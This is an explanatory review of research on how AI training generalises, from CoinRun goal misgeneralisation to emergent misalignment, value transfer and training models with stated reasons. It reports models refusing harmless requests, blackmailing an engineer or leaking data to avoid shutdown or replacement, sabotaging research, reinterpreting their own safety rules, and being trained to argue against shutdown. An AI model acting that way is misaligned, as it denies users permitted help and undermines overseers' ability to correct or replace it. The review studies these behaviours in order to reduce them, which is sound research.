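In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

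In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Some researchers consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

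An agent earns the same reward in every training level whether its goal is to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Even 100,000 levels therefore provide no evidence for one goal over the other, and which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that provide more frequent feedback.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was placed over quite a large area during training.

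The original levels already differed in layout and enemies, which taught the agents to cope with unfamiliar levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The household assistant could have the same problem. Fifty complaints about private messages read to guests may each involve a different sender and guest, and still fit all three of the original principles.

Varying the position of the reward does not remove every ambiguity. In one maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places. Because the reward was always both yellow and a line, the training did not establish whether its colour or its shape mattered. When the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

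### When a harmful lesson spreads

The CoinRun agents learned a goal that happened to coincide with the right one. Language models can also learn the intended lesson and extend it much too far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

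The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "do harm". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread from one to the other is ordinary generalisation, and that researchers can predict where it will be strongest before they train the model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompts in the harmful dataset and average its activations.
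2. Run the original model on a new prompt and measure how far its activations are from that average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.2.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful dataset, let it answer the new prompt, and have another language model score the answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

Li and colleagues did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They sorted 822 test prompts by distance from the training data, put them into groups of at most 20, and compared the groups' average scores. Answers were more harmful in groups closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers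 became less harmful with every step away from the data. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the harmful training.

The figure makes the prediction look somewhat better than it is. Averaging over groups hides differences between individual prompts, and the researchers reported results from the layer of each model with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The language model's scores were also imperfect, correlating at 0.60 with human ratings.

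Li and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the form of the data. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly replies that it rules out donating for six months. They rewrote examples like this as programming tasks with the same bad advice inside the code, and turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for advice. Changing the format while keeping the content weakened emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. A model that had simply learned to do harm should have been less sensitive to the format of its training data.

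### Has the model acquired a bad character?

The rival explanation is that harmful training brings out a general character, or *persona*, that the model can already imitate. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, describe personas as directions in a model's activations. The model acquires these directions during pretraining, and fine-tuning on harmful data amplifies some of them. In four models, such fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories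 about villains and domination.

On what Nadaf calls the *inference* account, a narrow lesson might bring out a persona because the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. Competent but harmful answers suggest a certain kind of author. The model uses its picture of the author in everything it writes, so changing that picture affects its answers on every subject.

To look for such a picture, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. He found the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and medicine. The overlap between domains scored 0.51, whereas random directions would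 score 0.0008. Removing the shared directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

This is strong evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that they explain why a narrow lesson spreads, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The results also come from a single model. When a judge scored that model's free-form answers, training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than training on the educational version, contrary to the original finding.

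Li and colleagues object that there is no single direction for bad conduct. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the medical direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

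They also compared fine-tuning to two ways of prompting a model to be evil. The table gives results for four models on prompts that the researchers had not selected for how easily they allow an evil answer.

| Source of the bad behaviour | Average harm score | Average correlation with distance | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
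| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

Only the fine-tuned models consistently behaved worse on prompts close to the insecure code. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have not simply switched to an evil persona. But a model might acquire a persona through training and still express it most strongly in situations that resemble the training data, as people sometimes do with habits picked up at work.

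The two accounts may therefore describe different parts of the same process. Shared directions could allow a harmful lesson to spread, while similarity to the training data could determine where it spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. An experiment that only partly suppressed Nadaf's directions and then measured the effect of distance from the training data could test whether the accounts are compatible. The evidence so far suggests that a model that learns a harmful lesson does not become equally bad everywhere.

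One of Nadaf's results helps separate the effect of breadth from that of number. When he spread a fixed amount of harmful data over four domains, broad misalignment increased by more than he could explain by combining the domains' separate effects or by the variety of the data alone. This fits the inference account, because an author who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be reckless in general than one who gives the same amount of bad advice about medicine alone.

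### Which situations count as close?

The distance between two situations in a model's activations does not explain why they are close. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the topic of a request from the task the model has to perform. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time, and tested each model on all twelve combinations.

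Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine, for example, would tend to tutor badly in finance too. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. The same pattern appeared in an artificial language where the researchers could control how similar the topics and tasks were. This fits Li's finding about format, since turning advice into code changes the task as well as the appearance of the text.

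If the same is true of values, training on the user's complaint might affect how the household assistant reads things aloud more than how it handles confidences on the kitchen screen, which is the opposite of what a user who cares about confidences would want.

A developer might hope to limit the spread by training more gently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this mostly weakens the lesson as well. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in others. To compare the rates, they converted each one into a position *z* on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The results then lay close to a straight line:

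*z*(new domain) = *α* + *β* × *z*(training domain).

The slope *β* describes how strongly the behaviour carries over. For a given pair of domains, different models and training settings mostly fell along the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line without changing the slope. The line was less reliable for predicting models left out of the fit, especially for unsafe answers.

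Restricting training to certain layers of the model did change the slope. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose half of a model's medical answers and 20 per cent of its DIY answers are unsafe, and further training raises the medical figure to 84 per cent. The DIY figure would then rise to 42 per cent with a slope of 0.63, but only to 32 per cent with a slope of 0.37. But flattery spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers the researchers trained.

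When a model is trained under an opening text that gives it an unusual character, what it learns tends to stay tied to that character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, researchers first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to make the model write normally under such an opening. Later lessons taught under the same opening then spread more widely in all nine conditions tested. Discretion taught through an elaborate role-play may therefore carry over less to everyday conversation.

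### From one value to another

These experiments mostly taught models to behave badly. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) taught models one good value at a time and measured the effect on other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices. They trained four models in two ways. One method used 4,000 pairs of answers for each value, with a label showing which answer in each pair better fit the value. Only 49 of the values had enough suitable pairs. The other method used 5,000 written demonstrations for each value.

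The researchers then tested every trained model on all 66 values. In each of 11,188 scenarios, two values recommended different actions, and the model had to choose. Let *a* be how strongly the original model supports a value across these scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ the same score after training on some other value. The transfer score is

(*a*′ − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) if support rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ *a* if it falls.

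The score is thus the share of the possible gain, or of the possible loss, that the training caused.

| Support before training | Support after training | Calculation | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 ÷ 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 ÷ 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 ÷ 0.40 | −0.25 |

Training on a value usually strengthened it, with average scores between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method. It also considerably changed values the model had not trained on. Training Qwen-3-8B on pairs of answers produced an average score of 0.33 for the target value, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. Some of the falls were probably unavoidable, since every scenario forces a choice between two values and more support for one means less for the other.

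Liu and colleagues tested ways to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the descriptions of two values had almost no relationship to actual transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods reached 0.45 by comparing the model's activations when it produced answers that supported or opposed each value. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer is not. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

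A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it does show that a list of values can be misleading about how they will interact. For example, one of the constitution values is to admit openly to withholding information instead of pretending not to know it. If a developer trained the household assistant only to keep confidences, it might begin to claim that there were no messages, which would be hard to predict from the wording of the two values.

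Similarity in activations also helped predict how firmly a model kept to its values. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then added a reply that went against those values to the conversation and let the model continue. Models trained on sets whose values had similar activations were more likely to return to their values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity in the values' wording made no clear difference.

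### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse requests it should grant, which is called *over-refusal*. The cause may resemble the CoinRun agent's mistake. If the training data include many requests that mention poison, and the model should refuse all of them, it may learn to refuse any request that mentions poison, including a parent's question about which houseplants are poisonous to toddlers. More examples of harmful requests would not correct this, but a few harmless questions about poison might.

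Good behaviour seems to spread widely from narrow training data. Askin and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. Such training may also make a model too cautious, but tests that count only harmful answers cannot detect this, since a model that refuses everything will pass. Detecting over-refusal requires testing the model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

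One of the agents that Goel and Gurevych tested leaked comparatively little but refused about two-fifths of its tasks. They compared finished agents, so we can't tell from their results how much of this caution came from safety training. Jin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training by comparing long rules with illustrative cases. The version of their model that better resisted an attack was also more helpful, so at least some over-refusal is unnecessary for safety.

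Other well-meant training can go too far in similar ways. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter users and make mistakes. Values on their list could also conflict over refusals. For example, the model should help with low-risk requests even if somebody could conceivably misuse the answer, but it should also be cautious in unclear situations. A developer who trains for caution may need to include examples of helping with low-risk requests to show where caution should stop.

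### Which differences should the training data cover?

A developer could address all these problems by broadening the training data to include more kinds of decision, especially rare and serious ones, and presenting each kind in many contexts and formats. The CoinRun results suggest that a small share of different cases can be enough to separate the intended goal from an accidental one. The added cases may not need verdicts. In *CoinRun*, an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved went back for it, although it received no reward information on those levels.

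But the researchers who moved the coin already knew that its position was the problem. A developer training a language model has to guess which differences matter, and nobody has a reliable way to list them. Conversations can differ in topic, task, format, length, tone and many other ways, so even a very large dataset will cover few of the possible combinations. Before Li and colleagues tested it, a developer might well have considered the difference between an advice column and a computer program superficial. Unusual examples may also be recognisably artificial, and the model could then learn to behave well only in situations that resemble a test.

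Distance in the model's activations is a partial guide to how far a value spreads. A developer could look for realistic requests that are far from the training data and add some of them. However, Li and colleagues found that distance is a poor guide for small changes, such as adding a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of a question. These additions often greatly changed how harmful the answers were, and distance hardly predicted how. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other answers predicted the changes better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can calculate it only after training a model and scoring its answers.

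What a model already knows also affects which examples are useful. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models arbitrary facts that followed a hidden pattern. For example, every European place had a crab as its emblem and every Asian place a zebra. A model's success in extending the pattern, such as from Paris to Munich, depended mainly on how easily a simple read-out could recover the underlying property, here the continent, from its activations before training. Across 70 such patterns, ease of recovery and success had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. Whether the model could state the original facts mattered less. The study tested facts rather than values, but a similar limit may apply to the household assistant. If its activations do not clearly separate messages sent in confidence from other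 messages, varied examples of betrayed confidences may not teach it the principle behind them.

Models that look alike can generalise differently from the same data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial geography problems. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and they did about equally well in this initial training. After fine-tuning on the same new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Most of the models did well on familiar combinations, regardless of how they did on unfamiliar ones. If large language models vary in this way, a developer who has found a broad enough set of examples for one version of the household assistant will have to test that set again on the next version.

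## Do stated reasons reduce the number of cases needed?

A developer who cannot guess which differences between cases matter could tell the model why a verdict was right. If the user explains that reading the message aloud was wrong because the sender had confided only in her, the household assistant can choose the principle about confidences over the other two without seeing another case. Explanation-based programs could learn from one example only after somebody had defined the goal concept, and a stated reason can serve as that definition. In May 2026, two groups of researchers connected with the AI developer Anthropic reported that training with reasons made language models behave better in unfamiliar situations. Other researchers have since reproduced some but not all of these results.

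### Refusing with and without an explanation

Anthropic found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm to protect themselves or their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in three scenarios where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

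The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 *demonstrations*, training examples that show the desired behaviour. The assistant refused to act unethically in every demonstration, but misconduct in the tests fell only to 15 per cent.

They then generated new responses to scenarios of this kind after adding an instruction to the prompt. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. In the new responses, the assistant still declined every time, but it more often discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses,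 and its misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. Results were similar when they compared datasets of exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of cases does not explain the difference.

The original demonstrations already included some reasons. In one published example, the assistant refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks. In an example generated with the instruction, it points out that altering performance data would falsify records, acknowledges that the measure it is judged by is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. The experiment therefore compared brief reasons with fuller ones. The instruction may also have changed other things, such as how readily the assistant raised objections with people.

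### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

A model trained on near-copies of a test may do well on the test without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid, where an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, asks how much of the network the automated defences may affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains that people who know the grid should decide, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

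Claude did most of the work of building the dataset:

1. The researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.
3. It drafted the prompt, including the user's message.
4. It reviewed the prompt and rewrote it to be more realistic.
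5. It answered, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test cases, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test cases, assistant declines with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
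| The same, with more cases | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | not stated | 2% |
| Advice, without step 6 | not stated | 19% |

The advice set matched the best result from near-test cases with one twenty-eighth of the text. The 85 million tokens of near-test cases also contained reasons, so adding reasons does not explain the reduction. It came from the change of situation, the rewriting, or both.

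The 19 per cent result is evidence against the idea that any explanation is enough. Even without step 6, the answers were advice on ethical problems from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so most of them presumably gave some reasons, yet training on them barely helped. The rewriting in step 6 may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test these separately.

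Training on the advice also helped outside the three scenarios. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-test cases. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-test cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

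### Teaching the reasons beforehand

A model can also learn the reasons before it sees any demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage for this. A *model specification*, or spec, is a developer's document stating how its model should behave and, often, why; Claude's constitution is one example. The researchers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. They train it on varied machine-written documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tune it on demonstrations.

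They illustrated the effect with a hypothetical developer who wants a model to value things that are affordable and easy to obtain, but has only conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences are consistent with liking affordable things, liking American things, or only liking certain cheeses.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

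Other copies received the documents and general training in conversation but no cheese preferences. They showed the corresponding values less strongly, so in this experiment the documents and demonstrations worked best together. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the cheese data were equally likely under either value, and the documents supplied a prior that favoured one of them. For the household assistant, documents about why people keep confidences might favour one of the three principles that fit the user's complaint.

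### Agents that learn of their replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on serious misconduct. In their tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration was a short exchange with one user question and the model's answer, without email or other tools.

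| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations in the middle row already contained reasoning about the spec, following an established method called deliberative alignment, so the documents added something that this reasoning had not supplied. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without written-out reasoning did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents.

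These experiments also provide the most direct evidence on how many cases are needed. The researchers kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations than without them to reach a comparable rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written-out reasoning and about 10 times fewer if they did.

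That count excludes the 41 million tokens of documents. Using them may still be worthwhile for a developer, since a language model can write documents from a short spec, whereas somebody has to check that demonstrations show the right behaviour. The advantage also disappeared on Qwen3 once there were enough demonstrations with reasoning. Both approaches then came close to zero misconduct, and the tests were too easy to show whether one was still better. Each point on these curves came from a single training run.

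### Explaining a rule or adding more rules

If reasons help because they settle cases that a rule leaves open, more detailed rules might do the same. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

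Adding subrules and adding explained values both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explained values. On Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. For example, a household assistant with the bare rule "do not reveal confidences" might argue that leaving a message open on the kitchen screen reveals nothing. A subrule about kitchen screens would rule out that argument, but not the same argument about a smart watch. An explanation that the sender trusted only the user would apply to both.

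Explanations made little difference in a harsher test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught three versions of a model the same five rules. One version was given no reason for the rules, one was told that its constitution assigned them, and one was given a reason based on a value. When rewarded for breaking the rules, all three learned to break them, and they differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. The value was American interests, which the spec used to justify even the rule against causing harm. A more natural justification might have held up better, but the result suggests that adding a reason is not enough to protect a rule when a model is rewarded for breaking it.

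### Was it the reasons or the writing?

In Anthropic's experiments, the responses that gave better reasons were also better in general. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) looked for the effect of a stated reason in a much simpler task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

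| What the training examples contained | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.3% |
| Solutions plus "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Solutions plus a neutral sentence about the problem belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |

The added sentence made the habit spread, even without direct training on producing the box. But a sentence that didn't mention boxes also had a large effect, which de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5 and 62.5 per cent. Without this control, they might have credited the whole improvement to the stated reason. The "reason" was also only a general statement of what the model does, which this report calls a principle. It did not explain why anyone should want boxes.

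A second experiment trained models on advice where animal welfare was relevant. One set of answers justified its recommendations by the animals' suffering, while a "stripped" set kept the practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the first set showed more concern for animals than the model trained on the stripped set. Since both sets contained reasons, the difference must come from what the reasons were about or from something else that the rewriting changed. When the researchers trained a model to argue against its own shutdown, the answers with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect, so the method can teach bad values as well as good ones.

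*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) includes another control of this kind. The main training text was about how the welfare of people, the natural world and AI systems depends on one another. The control was an equal amount of carefully reasoned writing about decisions, without that content. In 40 scenarios that tempted the model to sacrifice one party, the original model found an option that was good for all three 55 per cent of the time. The main text raised this to 82.5 per cent, while the control lowered it to 42.5 per cent. The test used only one model, one training run and 40 scenarios, so the fall after the control text could easily be chance, but the result counts against the idea that any thoughtful prose would have worked.

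These controls make it likely that the content of the reasons matters. Nobody has yet run the equivalent control on Anthropic's advice set, for example by rewriting the answers just as carefully but with practical reasons instead of ethical ones. Kutasov and two other researchers worked on both May studies, so the studies are less independent than two separate papers would usually be.

Broad improvement can also come from rewards instead of explanations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved its results on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it was trained on.

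### Attempts to reproduce the results

The most thorough outside check is by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They repeated the cheese experiment as closely as the published material allowed, on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from the cheese data, or merely make it more favourable to America or to affordable things whatever happens next. For a given value, they compared four versions of each model:

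interaction = (documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither).

Suppose a model chooses the more affordable item 40 per cent of the time with neither kind of training, 45 per cent after the cheese data, 55 per cent after the documents and 75 per cent after both. The interaction is (75 − 45) − (55 − 40) = 15 percentage points. It would be zero if the documents had the same effect with or without the cheese data.

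Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly above zero, one was barely above zero, and five could have been due to chance. Llama, the model from the original experiment, showed an interaction of 16 points for America but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". They ran each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Still, a developer could not rely on the documents to determine which value a given model would learn.

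The results on agents replicated much better. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li's team had released, and those trained on both documents and demonstrations had misconduct rates of 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3, close to the published 5 and 7 per cent. Models that Baines and colleagues trained themselves had rates of 6 and 11 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports trying both methods on a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved the model's behaviour on all four tests, each of which differed from the training data in an important way. Training on documents beforehand helped on most of them. For many weeks, the team got no benefit from the documents, often because the model lost other abilities. Early versions could list the traits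 when asked but did not reliably act on them.

Documents did even less in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles in which an AI system made the right choice, including why it rejected the alternative. The training affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. On more realistic tests, the model did about as well as one trained on documents in which AI systems chose badly, and on agentic tasks neither model differed from one trained without such documents. OpenAI followed the documents with training in mathematics, coding and reasoning and included no demonstrations of good conduct, so its results don't directly contradict Li's. Li's models also did much worse with documents alone. Stated reasons may therefore make demonstrations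 more effective without being able to replace them.

### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Developers would most like stated reasons to cover situations for which there are no demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews according to a seven-clause charter. Documents described all seven clauses, but the later demonstrations required only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion weights) chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without them. A 27-billion-weight Gemma model chose correctly 37 and 26 per cent of the time, respectively. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents.

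Part of the gain on the two missing clauses came from worked examples in the documents, since the gain shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of the clauses. Midtraining documents can themselves contain judged cases, so counting only demonstrations can overstate the reduction in cases.

This was a much more severe test of rules than of reasons. In the documents, the clerk's whole purpose was to apply the charter exactly, and the charter ranks crews by details such as the number of days since their last voyage. A model that failed to retain one of these clauses could not infer it from the others. By contrast, someone who understands why confidences matter is more likely to work out what to do with a kitchen screen.

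### When cases contradict the reasons

Real collections of verdicts contain mistakes, so a model may be trained on reasons that conflict with a few of its cases. In the trading world, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the cheapest bid later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest bid over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens about it. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

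The Bayesian account explains how a small minority of informative cases can correct a mistaken generalisation or destroy a good one. The 8,028 unchanged demonstrations fit both motives equally well, so they are not evidence for either, while the other 164 all favour the cheapest bid. Similarly, moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels helped agents learn the intended goal.

Baines and colleagues also added bad demonstrations to Li's experiment on agents. When 2 per cent of the demonstrations violated the spec, misconduct by Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent if the model had read the documents and from 44 to 65 per cent if it had not. The increases were similar, at 25 and 21 percentage points, so the model with the documents still misbehaved about half as often only because it had started from a lower rate. With 20 per cent bad demonstrations, Qwen2.5 with the documents misbehaved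 as often as it had before any training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the demonstrations were bad.

Later training can weaken what a model has learned, even if it contains no bad examples. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material could erase the behaviour that Li's demonstrations had taught. The behaviour lasted better in models that had also been trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training Claude on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the same values.

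### Reasons and over-extension

Most of these tests would not detect over-extension. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when trying to teach Gemini to ask for clarification if a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible, but the examples showed only situations that called for clarification, and the model learned to ask for it all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

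The team's most successful document on the desired traits explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. The researchers did not test whether those explanations caused the improvement. In the animal-welfare experiment, the trained model gave normal answers to programming and science questions, so teaching a lesson with reasons does not necessarily change a model's answers on unrelated topics.

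A stated reason can still be too broad to single out one principle. If the user tells the household assistant that it was wrong to read the message aloud "because that was private", the reason fits all three original principles and may even favour the one that forbids any mention of personal facts. If the user instead says "because Maria told me that in confidence, though I don't mind people knowing my surname", the assistant would know to keep the diagnosis from the guest, and could still give the courier the surname for the delivery.

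## What should a learner do when only one case has been judged?

Users often complain without giving a reason. If the household assistant's user says only "that was wrong", the assistant has one verdict and three principles that fit it. It can respond in several ways, and each risks a different error.

| Response to a single verdict | Error it risks |
|---|---|
| Keep several principles in play | The right one may be missing from the list |
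| Ask about another situation | The questions may be tiresome or tell the assistant little |
| Hold back in unfamiliar situations | The assistant may withhold what the user wanted it to pass on |
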